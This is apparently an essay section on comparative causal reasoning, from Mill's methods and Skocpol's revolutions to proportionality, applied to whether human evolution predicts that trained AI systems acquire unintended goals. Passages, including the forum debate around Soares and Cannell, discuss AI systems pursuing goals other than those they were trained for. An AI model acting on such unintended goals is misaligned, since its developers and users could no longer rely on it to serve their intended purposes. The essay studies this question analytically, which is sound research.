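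Researchers can deal with deliberate concealment by comparing what people said in public with what they said when they expected privacy. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong did this for the Vietnam War and found that American leaders used mostly the same historical analogies in both settings, except that they mentioned France's disastrous war in Vietnam only in private. Researchers can also predict what secret records will contain. Checkel used interviews and the documents then available to make predictions about discussions inside international organizations, and minutes released later confirmed them. A researcher could likewise predict what a company's internal files contain before a court makes them public.

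Arguments from corporations and from human evolution share a problem, which is that the causes at work in one case may differ from those in another. Because there are many corporations, researchers can at least check whether an explanation of one firm's conduct holds for others. No other species has developed contraception, so people who argue from human evolution have no second case of quite the same kind.

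## Whether comparing several precedents isolates the causes

No other case closely resembles human evolution, but it is one of many processes that shape an agent towards some goal. People could compare it with dog breeding, for example, or with how parents raise children. If several such processes led to the same outcome, something they have in common may have caused it.

### Mill's two methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out rules for finding causes by comparison. His chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry* starts with the two simplest. The method of agreement is to compare several cases in which the outcome occurred. If they have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. The method of difference is to compare a case in which the outcome occurred with one in which it did not. If they differ in only one circumstance,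 that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it.

Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the method of agreement with four students who go to the school nurse.

| Student | Pizza | French fries | Iced tea | Coleslaw | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

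A few other foods, such as a cookie, went to only one student each. Coleslaw is the only thing all four ate, so by this method it is the cause.

For the method of difference, suppose a fifth student had the same lunch as the third but without the coleslaw, and stayed well.

| Student | Pizza | Iced tea | Coleslaw | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | Yes | Yes | No | No |

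Mill trusted the method of difference far more, because the method of agreement can mislead whenever an outcome has several possible causes. The coleslaw might have been harmless, and bad pizza might have made two of the students ill and bad fries the other two. Mill's example is a pair of extremely selfish people whose upbringings have one thing in common. That thing may not have made them selfish, since people become selfish in many ways. The comparison between the third and fifth students doesn't have this weakness. If they really differed only in whether they ate the coleslaw, then the coleslaw helped make the third student ill, whatever happened to the others.

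More cases make the method of agreement more reliable only if they differ from the earlier ones in ways that might affect the outcome. The nurse would learn very little about which food was bad from ten more ill students who ate exactly what the first one ate. Mill thought one case that rules out a possible cause is worth more than any number of cases that don't.

### Mill's warning about social questions

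Mill opposed using these methods on social questions such as whether tariffs make a country rich. The method of difference would need two countries that are alike in everything except their tariffs. Mill argued that no such pair could exist, because tariffs have causes too. If two countries' tariffs differ, something else must have differed first, such as their interests or opinions, and that difference may also affect how rich they are.

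The method of agreement is no better here. Even if several rich countries had nothing in common except tariffs, each might have grown rich for its own reasons, because wealth has many causes. A rich country without tariffs shows that a country can grow rich without them, but tariffs may still have helped the countries that had them. Similarly, a driver missing from one precedent for AI may have been essential in another.

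Mill saw the same problem in medicine. Suppose mercury helps people recover from some disease, but so do many other things. Some patients will recover without mercury, and others will take it and not recover. Someone who expected every patient who took mercury to recover, and no one else, would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Mill recommended working out what each cause tends to do by itself, predicting their combined effect, and checking the prediction against history. According to Kurzman's *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025), few social scientists had heard of Mill's methods in 1970, but within a decade the methods of agreement and difference were part of the standard training in comparative research. Most people who used them overlooked both Mill's objections and the alternative he recommended, which was modelled on astronomy.

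### Skocpol's comparison of revolutions

The sociologist Theda Skocpol helped make the methods popular with *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). In it, she asks why France, Russia and China had social revolutions, which transform a country's class structure as well as its government. Skocpol and Somers (1980) explain the design in *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*. Eighteenth-century France, Russia in 1917 and China after 1911 differed in many ways that other theorists considered decisive, so Skocpol looked for causes that all three shared. She then compared the three countries with others that were similar in many respects but had no successful social revolution.

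Skocpol concluded that in all three countries the old government broke down, largely under pressure from stronger foreign rivals, and rural life was organized in a way that let peasants revolt on a large scale. She used different contrasts to support each part of this argument. Prussia after its defeat by Napoleon and Japan in the 1860s also faced threatening foreign powers, but their governments reformed themselves and survived. England in the 1640s and Germany in 1848 had serious political crises, but landlords kept enough control of the countryside to prevent a general peasant revolt.

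The comparison also eliminated rival explanations. According to a reconstruction by the political scientist James Mahoney, one was relative deprivation, people's anger at having less than they feel they deserve. That anger also existed in the countries without social revolutions. Another was revolt by urban workers, which occurred in some of those countries and did not feature in the Chinese case.

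In an earlier article, *France, Russia, China*, Skocpol had said that the contrasting cases should otherwise be as similar as possible. None of hers was nearly as good a match as the fifth student. England in the 1640s and China in the 1910s differed in far more than the organization of their villages, so Skocpol had to rely mostly on her knowledge of each country's history to show that those other differences didn't matter.

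### Lieberson's two drivers

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), used traffic accidents to show how such comparisons can go wrong. Two drunk drivers run a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, while the other, by luck, meets no other car.

| Driver | Drunk | Speeding | Ran a red light | Car coming from the right | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
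| First | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The two drivers differ only in whether another car was coming, so by the method of difference, the other car caused the accident. Drunkenness and the red light appear not to have contributed, because they were present in both cases.

This absurd result comes from assuming that there is a single cause and that causes don't interact, which Lieberson thought researchers must do when they use Mill's methods on a few cases. In the example, running the light is dangerous because another car may be coming, so it makes no sense to choose between the red light and the other car as the cause.

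They also have to assume that causes are deterministic, so that a cause always produces its effect. Drunkenness makes a crash more likely, even though most drunk drivers get home safely and some sober drivers crash. A handful of cases can't reveal that kind of influence. Lieberson adds that the measurements must be free of errors, since one wrong entry can rule out the real cause.

The list of factors must also be complete. If nobody had recorded the other car, the two drivers would look identical and the method would identify no cause. If the only recorded difference were that the first driver wore a hat, the method would wrongly identify the hat as the cause.

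The political scientist Barbara Geddes tested Skocpol's claim linking foreign threats to revolution against Latin American history. She found that some countries lost wars without having a revolution, and that some revolutions did not follow a defeat. Jasjeet Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that these exceptions refute Skocpol only if the link is supposed to hold every time. Revolution was still more likely after a defeat than without one, so the same data support a probabilistic version of the claim.

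### What elimination can establish

Mahoney replied to critics such as Lieberson by stating more carefully what each method eliminates. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome never occurs, and a sufficient cause is one that always produces it. The method of agreement can show that a factor isn't necessary, because the outcome occurred without it. The method of difference can show that a factor isn't sufficient, because the factor was present and the outcome didn't occur.

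On this reading, the comparison of the two drivers correctly shows that running a red light while drunk is not sufficient for an accident, since the second driver did so without having one. The mistake was to conclude that doing so played no part in the first driver's accident.

*A Tale of Two Cultures* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2006) says that researchers who study a few cases often look for INUS causes. An INUS cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Running the light, for example, could not have caused the crash without another car, but the two together were enough, and crashes can happen in many other ways.

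Elimination can be very useful against overstated causal claims. The sociologist Barrington Moore, whose work Skocpol and Somers discuss, noticed that Indian peasants had suffered about as much as Chinese peasants without starting a massive revolutionary movement. Suffering on that scale was therefore not enough to cause one. The historian Robert Brenner likewise rejected explanations of European economic growth based on trade or population, because the same trends had different results in eastern and western Europe. Neither argument establishes that the rejected factor was irrelevant or that the author's preferred cause is right.

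Mahoney's reading avoids Lieberson's assumption of a single cause, but a necessary or sufficient cause is still deterministic, so one real exception, or one mistake in the records, is enough to eliminate it. Researchers can weaken the claim to "almost always necessary", but then they need more cases to test it. Jason Seawright reports in *Beyond Mill* that researchers now think much less of such comparisons, partly because the assumptions are so implausible. Seawright agrees that they are weak evidence of causes but thinks cases are still worth comparing.

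### Ragin's combinations

The sociologist Charles Ragin proposed qualitative comparative analysis, or QCA, in *The Comparative Method* (1987). Researchers using QCA treat each case as a combination of factors. They list every possible combination in a table and record the outcome of each. When two combinations have the same outcome and differ in only one factor, that factor made no difference there, so the researchers drop it and merge the two.

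Ragin's imaginary example is about why strikes succeed.

| Booming market for the product | Threat of sympathy strikes | Large strike fund | Strike succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The method of agreement would eliminate all three factors, because none is present in every successful strike. QCA finds a pattern. With a booming market and a large fund, strikes succeed whether or not other workers threaten to join. With a threat of sympathy strikes and no large fund, they succeed whatever the market is like. The result is

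success = (booming market AND large fund) OR (sympathy threat AND no large fund).

The strike fund helps in one combination and hurts in the other, perhaps because other workers are less willing to help strikers who already have plenty of money. Someone who asked only whether strike funds help strikes would miss this difference.

But each new factor doubles the number of combinations. Three factors give 8, and ten give 1,024. Researchers rarely find a historical example of each, so they have to leave rows empty or guess what would have happened. Later versions of QCA allow a factor to be partly present and a combination to produce its outcome only most of the time, but they don't fill the empty rows.

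### Four precedents for instilling a goal

The following table applies these methods to four processes from which we might learn something about AI training. Natural selection has no intentions, but we can treat genetic fitness as its goal for comparison. Dog breeders want a sheepdog that herds, shareholders want managers to make money for them, and parents want children to share their values. The outcome being compared is that the agent often sacrifices this goal for something else it wants.

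There are four candidate drivers. The process may judge the agent only by its results, not its motives. The agent may face conditions unlike those that shaped it, it may have nobody to correct it, and it may be able to plan ahead. All the entries are simplifications, and several are debatable.

| Process | Only results count | New conditions | No correction | Plans ahead | Goal often sacrificed |
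|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholder incentives on firms | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upbringing of children | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selective breeding of sheepdogs | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The three failures are that humans use contraception, managers buy other companies to run something bigger, and many children abandon their parents' religion. The method of agreement rules out "only results count" because parents also care about motives. It rules out "new conditions" because bonuses and share prices keep influencing managers as conditions change, and "no correction" because boards can dismiss managers and parents can scold children. Only planning ahead is present in all three failures, and the sheepdogs, which mostly do as breeders intended, lack it. The table seems to show that planning ahead is the cause.

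But many children keep most of their parents' values. If we change the last entry for children to "No", planning is no longer sufficient for failure, because children plan and the process worked for them. In the two remaining failures, humans and firms, only results count and the agent plans ahead. Children lack the first driver and sheepdogs lack the second, so the cause now appears to be the combination.

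Even that conclusion needs a guess, because the table covers only four of the 16 possible combinations of the four drivers. To say that the other two drivers don't matter, someone using QCA has to assume that a planning agent judged only by results would also go wrong in new conditions with correction, and in familiar conditions without it. None of the four precedents is an example of either case.

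We can instead restore the entry for children and change the one for sheepdogs. Some sheepdogs chase cars and cyclists, so one could say that breeding gave them a love of chasing that sometimes interferes with herding. If that counts as sacrificing the goal, all four processes failed and no driver is common to all of them. The method of agreement then finds no cause, although only our opinion of sheepdogs has changed.

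The table has another problem that recoding its entries wouldn't fix. If we added a column for whether the agents are humans or groups of humans, it would read "Yes" for humans, firms and children and "No" for sheepdogs, exactly like the column for planning. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether planning or being human explains the failures. The two explanations have very different implications for AI, since a capable AI system can plan ahead but isn't human. The three failures may not even be independent, since managers and children share the same evolved human nature. To separate the explanations, we would need an agent that plans but isn't human, and the most obvious candidate is an AI system, which is the target of the analogy.

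### Choosing cases by their outcome

The "golden rule" of comparison in the MIT slides is not to choose cases by their outcome. People who worry about AI tend to break this rule, because they naturally look for precedents in which something went wrong. Suppose that out of 200 attempts to instil a goal, 100 failed and 100 worked, and that the agent could plan ahead in 90 of each. Someone who studied only the failures would find planning in 90 percent of them and might blame it, even though half the attempts failed both with planning agents (90 out of 180) and without them (10 out of 20).

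Studying only failures is sometimes enough. A single failure without planning, for example, would show that planning isn't necessary for failure. Seawright notes that other scholars have disputed the early criticism of comparative research for selection bias, and Skocpol did include countries without revolutions. But to find out whether a factor makes failure more likely, researchers also need to study successes, such as guide dogs that reliably lead their owners around obstacles. These are easy to overlook because nobody cites them as warnings.

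## How to tell which similarities matter

After listing the likely causes, people still have to decide how to describe them, and the description can determine whether the target has those causes. One engineer might say that the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell because it was a suspension bridge in a strong wind. Another might blame its solid girders, which were 8 feet deep on a 2,800-foot span. The replacement bridge fits the first description but not the second. Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria for deciding which features matter and how much detail to keep.

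### Removal

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have occurred without the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without them either, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

The philosopher James Woodward and other interventionists define causes, roughly, by imagining an ideal experiment that changes one feature and can affect the outcome only through that feature. Real changes seldom isolate one feature this way. When engineers replaced the shallow solid girders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with deep open trusses, they changed the deck's stiffness and shape together, so we can't tell from the new bridge's survival how much each change contributed.

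"Without the feature" is also vague until somebody says what would replace it. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives the example of a car that crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour. It would have crashed at any speed above 30, but would have been safe at 20. Someone who compared 50 only with 40 would wrongly conclude that speed made no difference.

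Removing a feature can also fail to reveal a real cause if something else would have produced the same outcome in its place. The factory manager, for example, might have bribed an inspector if the river had been guarded. People should check for such backups before dismissing a feature.

### Stability

A feature can pass the removal test in one setting and make no difference in another. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Stability comes in degrees. Woodward's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* contrasts a shot through the heart with a piece of paper dropped from a tall building. The shot would have killed the victim even if the weather or the victim's income had been different, but a slight change in the wind would have changed where the paper landed. Woodward describes stable relationships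 as more "exportable" to new situations, which matters for arguments from analogy because they apply a relationship from one situation to another.

Joshua Knobe's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives an example of a relationship that doesn't carry over well to other settings. Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. She has genes for dark skin, so she never learns to read. With different genes she would have gone to school, so her genes pass the removal test. But in a society without racism they would have no effect on her reading. Woodward adds that a standard measure of heritability would be close to its maximum for illiteracy in Samantha's society, because the measure ignores stability.

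Nobody can check every background condition. Knobe reports that people's values influence which ones they consider, so they readily imagine a society without racism even when they think it very unlikely. Woodward agrees but points out that whether a relationship would survive a particular change is an objective matter. For an analogy, the changes that matter most are the differences between source and target. A cause might have the same effect in every human society, yet that effect might depend on people having bodies or childhoods. Its stability among humans would then be little evidence that it has the same effect in AI.

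Stability also helps us judge which absences count as causes. Arguments about AI often cite absences, as when people blame a failure on a lack of correction. If somebody locked in a room dies without food, it seems natural to call the absence of food the cause, since starvation kills under almost any conditions. Woodward would not have written a certain paragraph if a large meteor had struck him five minutes earlier, but few people would say the absence of a meteor caused the paragraph. That link is fragile, because even without a meteor, a phone call might have led him to choose slightly different words.

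### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie, whose trainers have taught her to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured.

A description of a cause is proportional if it contains neither more nor less detail than the effect needs. "Red" is a proportional description of what makes Sophie peck. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two ways a description can fail to be proportional. "Coloured" is false, because she ignores other colours. "Scarlet" omits that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

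Suppose people use this one peck to predict what Sophie will do with two new targets, and treat their description as the complete cause.

| Description of the cause | Prediction for a crimson target | Prediction for a cyan target |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | No peck | No peck |
| Red | Peck | No peck |
| Coloured | Peck | Peck |
| What Sophie does | Peck | No peck |

Someone who says "scarlet" rejects a good analogy, between scarlet and crimson. Someone who says "coloured" accepts a bad one, between scarlet and cyan.

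An overly specific description of a cause can still be true. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober give the example of a formula that produces 6 from an input of either 3 or 22. If the input was 3, it seems right to say that the 3 caused the result, although 22 would have produced it too. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, add that people sometimes choose a simpler generalization that leaves out some dependencies, probably because it is easier to use or applies more widely.

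The right amount of detail depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that smoking makes a difference to most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke accounts for only some of them. "Smoking" is therefore the better description for a campaign to prevent the disease, but someone assessing whether a new smokeless product is safe needs to know about the carcinogens.

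### Strevens's procedure

The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a way to find the right level of detail. It starts with a causal model, a detailed set of statements that logically entail the outcome and trace how its causes produced it. One then deletes or weakens statements until any further change of this kind would break the entailment. The remaining statements describe what made a difference to the outcome.

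When a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact mass and speed affect where each splinter lands. But to explain only why the window broke, it is enough to say that a rock hit it hard enough. A feature can therefore influence events without making a difference to the outcome we want to explain. Strevens, in *Depth*, gives the example of collisions between gas molecules, which make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, the rule relating its pressure to its volume.

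For the Tacoma bridge, the procedure would delete the date and the colour. It would weaken "girders 8 feet deep" to "a deck flexible enough to twist", and "steel plates" to "sides that wind cannot pass through". Weakening all of this to "a suspension bridge in a strong wind" would go too far, because the 1950 bridge also fits this description and is still standing.

The procedure has a loophole. A sonic boom can also break a window, so "a rock or a sonic boom hit it" is weaker than "a rock hit it" but still entails that the window broke. Strevens closes the loophole by requiring cohesion, meaning that the processes a description covers must be closely similar in their fundamental physics. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure is meant to find the description with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

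Critics find cohesion vague, and some think it excludes good science. Biologists use the same equations for many kinds of predator and prey, though lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens lets scientists take the underlying details for granted in such cases, but considers the resulting explanations shallower. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that biologists who use the equations don't seem to consider these explanations shallower.

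Still, it is reasonable to ask why very different systems behave alike, and physicists can sometimes answer. Magnets and fluids behave similarly near their critical points, where they change from one phase to another, and a mathematical analysis shows that most of their physical details don't affect this behaviour. People who put evolution and AI training under one broad description need a comparable reason to think the differences don't matter. Otherwise their category may, like jade in Kim's example, be one name for two unrelated things.

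### Two descriptions of human evolution

Whether AI training shares a mechanism with human evolution depends on how broadly the mechanism is described. Both fit "selection for a criterion", but only evolution fits "selection of genomes that build learning brains". AI developers usually adjust the network that does the thinking, whereas evolution changed the genes, and each brain then learned for itself.

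This disagreement came up in a 2023 forum discussion. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, the AI researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), argued that AI systems will not care about what people train them to care about. He expects them to care instead about various things that correlate with the training signal. He compares this to natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness but produced people who want tasty food, with complications such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted.

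In the comments on *AI as a science*, one reader objected that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of a network. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, and the reader thought that considering this process made misalignment look much less likely. Another commenter called this a nitpick, arguing that evolution still shows that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it.

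The reply was that the difference is extremely relevant, because lessons from evolution carry over to AI only if the two processes share enough causal structure. Otherwise, people are playing "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whatever category suits its conclusion. On this view, the category here exists only because somebody decided to call both processes optimization. The commenter who had called the difference a nitpick answered that the argument did not need a reference class. In the commenter's view, considering evolution helps people notice features of AI training that make unwanted goals more likely, and they can then forget about evolution and think about AI.

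Each side is right about a different claim. The broad description is enough to show that selecting for something can fail to produce a desire for it, and for that claim, details about genomes are as unnecessary as "scarlet". But it is too weak to show that AI systems will probably have unintended goals, because it also fits the breeding of sheepdogs, which mostly worked.

It doesn't follow that the narrow description is correct. To apply the removal test, we ask whether people would still have ended up wanting things other than fitness if selection had acted directly on what their brains learned. If they would have, the genomes are incidental to this outcome; otherwise, the genomes helped cause it, and "selection for a criterion" leaves out a cause. Nobody can run that experiment, but the question is about causes, and people can look for evidence on it. Whether AI training has an equivalent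 cause is a further question.

Other commenters argued about the mathematics. One claimed that when the steps are very small, mutation and selection become equivalent to gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network by small corrections. Another doubted that the two share much beyond local improvement and chance. Even a proof that they search in equivalent ways would not settle the dispute, because the objection was about what evolution searches through, which is genomes.

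Some critics of the analogy add that a shared cause can have different effects depending on how it combines with other causes. If learning agents simply did what they had been rewarded for, an AI system used for the tasks it was trained on would behave as its developers intended. People would still behave unlike their ancestors, because each generation learns in different surroundings. A useful description therefore has to include how the causes fit together.

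### Too narrow and too broad

Any two cases differ if described in enough detail. The designers of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge mistakenly dismissed the wind failures of earlier bridges because those bridges were shorter and lighter. A critic can dismiss any analogy in the same way, by adding details until the target no longer fits.

The opposite error is to describe the mechanism so broadly that everything fits. Franklin-Hall shows that proportionality can even encourage this. Suppose Sophie would also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain. The description that best covers the conditions for pecking is then "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Likewise, an ecologist could no longer say that rabbits are scarce because foxes multiplied. The ecologist would have to cite foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza,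 or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, which gives almost no information about what actually happened.

Requiring stability doesn't solve the problem. We can add to each item on the list the conditions it needs to work, such as enough light for Sophie to see the target. The relationship then holds under all conditions, because the description already includes the ones it needs. Franklin-Hall compares the result to Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

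A description that covers more cases isn't necessarily more informative. Galileo's law describes falling objects and Boyle's law describes gases. Joining them with "and" makes a law that applies to more things than either does, but we learn no more about the pressure of a gas from it than from Boyle's law alone.

Franklin-Hall also argues that proportionality, taken literally, cannot rule out descriptions that are too narrow. If the only alternatives are scarlet and cyan, then every change of colour changes what Sophie does, and "scarlet" is as proportional as "red". The philosopher Jennifer McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that this depends on what colours are possible. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, "scarlet" is a good description. If a target could be any colour, "scarlet" is too narrow, because scarlet and cyan don't cover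 all the possibilities. On this view, people have to decide which possibilities are relevant before they can say which description is proportional.

### Fixing the description first

None of these criteria picks out a single correct description, so people can choose one that gives the answer they want. A simple safeguard is to fix the description before checking the target. It should state the outcome, the drivers, the alternatives to each driver, and what would count as finding that driver in the target. Any later correction should be based on evidence about the source. The safeguard is imperfect because most people who argue about AI already know something about how developers train it, but it makes it obvious when somebody changes the description to save a conclusion.

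The description should also account for the times when the outcome did not occur in the source case. At Tacoma, "a flexible deck with solid sides in a wind above the threshold" explains why the bridge collapsed, but not why the deck didn't twist during the windy hours beforehand. To explain that, the description has to include the slipped cable band, which someone who looked only at the moment of failure would have left out.

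Human evolution had successes too. Most people eat when they are hungry, keep away from cliff edges and look after their children, which helped their ancestors' genes to spread. A description of what went wrong has to explain both why people do these things and why they use contraception.

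## Why humans do not maximize genetic fitness

People who argue from human evolution often say that humans "don't care about fitness". To look for the causes, we first need a more exact description of this outcome, starting with what fitness is.

### Hamilton's rule

A gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives, because relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when the help is worth its cost. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, natural selection favours a social behaviour if

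rb − c > 0,

where c is the cost to the fitness of the individual who helps, b is the benefit to the fitness of the recipient, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

Suppose some kind of help leaves the helper with one fewer surviving child on average and the recipient with three more. If the recipient is a sibling, rb − c is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so a gene for giving this help will spread. If the recipient is a cousin, rb − c is 0.125 × 3 − 1 = −0.625, so the gene will become rarer.

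An individual's inclusive genetic fitness is the number of offspring the individual has through its own efforts, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by relatedness. Nieces and nephews who would have existed anyway do not count. Biologists still disagree about how much Hamilton's rule explains, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* acknowledges, but the definition is clear enough to compare with what people do.

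Fitness is also an average. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating it as the number of offspring that a given design of animal typically produces. A healthy person who dies young in an accident may have no children, but that doesn't make the design poor.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that humans do not maximize fitness may mean any of these:

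- People do not consciously aim at fitness.
- People behave in ways that produce much less fitness than they could.
- The human species is a failure by evolution's standard.

These claims are independent. Trees have no aims, and some spread their genes very well. Symons describes researchers who thought human behaviour was surprisingly good at promoting fitness, yet firmly denied that people were trying to promote it. They argued that people promoted it better because they didn't know they were doing so. A species can also become very numerous while most of its members have fewer offspring than they could.

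In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares hopes everyone can agree that people don't literally optimize for fitness and often give some of it up for other things they value. This claim is about people's aims and behaviour, not about whether the species has failed.

Sperm donation is a good test of whether men want above all to spread their genes, because a donor can have children whom other people carry, feed and bring up. A man with that aim should be eager to donate, yet few men seek to. Many countries limit the number of families one donor can help, but even a few extra children would be a large gain in fitness for little effort. Donating offers none of the things that led men to have children in the past, such as sex, a partner or a child to raise.

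### The fall in the number of children

The best evidence about behaviour is the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes a first stage in which the typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three. This stage lasted from the later nineteenth century until about 1970 in most of Europe. Women then began having their first child later. In countries such as Germany and Spain, they started at around 30, while earlier generations had usually started by 25. Fertility often fell below two children per woman, too few to replace the population.

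Living standards rose throughout this period, and animals usually reproduce more when they have more resources. Fertility also fell outside Europe. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that people with very different religions, languages and economies have increasingly limited themselves to about two children or fewer over the past 200 years.

Symons points out that most people choose to have many fewer children than they know they could. They can see couples of ordinary means with very large families and decide not to copy them, so ignorance can't explain why humans don't maximize genetic fitness.

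Having a small family might still increase parents' fitness if concentrating on two children gives them more grandchildren. According to *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, differences in how many children survived may have mattered more over most of human evolution than differences in how many were born. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off between the number of children and their later success in Finnish church records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But Colleran found no evidence that the descendants of modern small families eventually make up for the smaller number of children. Researchers have also found it extremely difficult to model conditions under which families that have few children, late in life, outlast families that have many.

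Limiting births is much older than the demographic transition. Devices like condoms go back at least 5,000 years, and some foraging peoples have practised infanticide. In Bugos and McCarthy's study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. A mother who has to carry her children from camp to camp may lose both if she tries to raise two at once, so having fewer could leave her with more survivors. Infanticide therefore isn't good evidence that foragers neglected their fitness. It is much harder to explain in this way why a couple with a house and a pension has only one child.

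### Wealth before and after the transition

If people had as many children as they could afford, the rich would have the most. That was once roughly true. According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, studies of small-scale societies have often found that wealthier people had more children, and the link was particularly clear for men. There are many exceptions, especially among groups that depend on markets.

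Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015) report in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* that the link tends to reverse during the transition. They studied 22 communities in rural Poland partway through the transition. Wealth and status generally had opposite effects on fertility, and the pattern varied between communities.

*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* gives a clearer case, based on 6,802 Chilean women born between 1961 and 1970. Women of higher social and economic position started having children later and stopped earlier. They had their children closer together but still had fewer than poorer women.

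Some of the apparent reversal may come from the way researchers measure wealth. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children, but the link was strongest for income in the year before a birth. This suggests that having children reduces women's income, and that high income does not necessarily keep families small. Higher net worth was associated with more children, at least among white women. Wealth therefore does not always lower fertility today, but many people with plenty of resources do not use them to have more children.

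### Eight billion people

Some people think it absurd to call humans an evolutionary failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell rates humans as more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by extinct species of clever dinosaurs or elephants. Symons reports a similar remark by the anthropologist John Tooby that people can't have behaved too badly for their fitness since the invention of farming, because the population has grown so much.

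Critics of Cannell reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that make the population larger. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy slightly reduces everybody's offspring. The gene will spread even if it shrinks the population or drives the species to extinction. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

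Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter because humans do well on any reasonable one. Cannell also argues that selection acts on groups and whole species. The critics accept that group and species selection occur, but think they are weak compared with competition between genes in the same population.

The size of the human population is strong evidence that the species hasn't failed so far, but it says little about how people behave, because a population can grow quickly when fewer children die, even if couples have fewer children than they could. Using evolution to predict that optimization will end in total failure requires claiming that the species failed, which is false or at least premature. This objection doesn't apply to the more modest argument that people came to want things other than fitness.

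### Whether fitness was ever the target

Other critics deny that there was any goal for humans to abandon. In their view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the thing being selected.

They illustrate this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, which together carry 120 copies of a gene's pale version and 80 of its dark version. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate moths and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, these carry 5,400 copies of the pale version and 2,600 of the dark. The fitness of the pale version is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the fitness of the dark version is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. These figures measure how much the breeder favoured pale moths, but the breeder wanted paleness and had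 no interest in fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot made dark colouring better camouflage for peppered moths in English cities, and pale colouring regained the advantage when the air became cleaner. The critics conclude that selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including for sex, children and many other things, and that people still act on them. They cite a 2022 survey in which only 22 percent of respondents had no children and wanted none.

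The comparison with the breeder is imperfect because the breeder chose paleness first, and the fitness of the pale gene followed from that choice. In the wild, birds eat the moths they notice, so a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. This effect on reproduction explains why selection favoured dark moths in one century and pale moths in another. We can therefore reasonably say that selection rewarded reproduction, provided we do not take this to mean that evolution wanted anything.

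Symons partly agrees with the critics. Symons argues that fitness maximizing is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer", so there was no such goal for people to depart from. But Symons also insists that people have far fewer children than they could.

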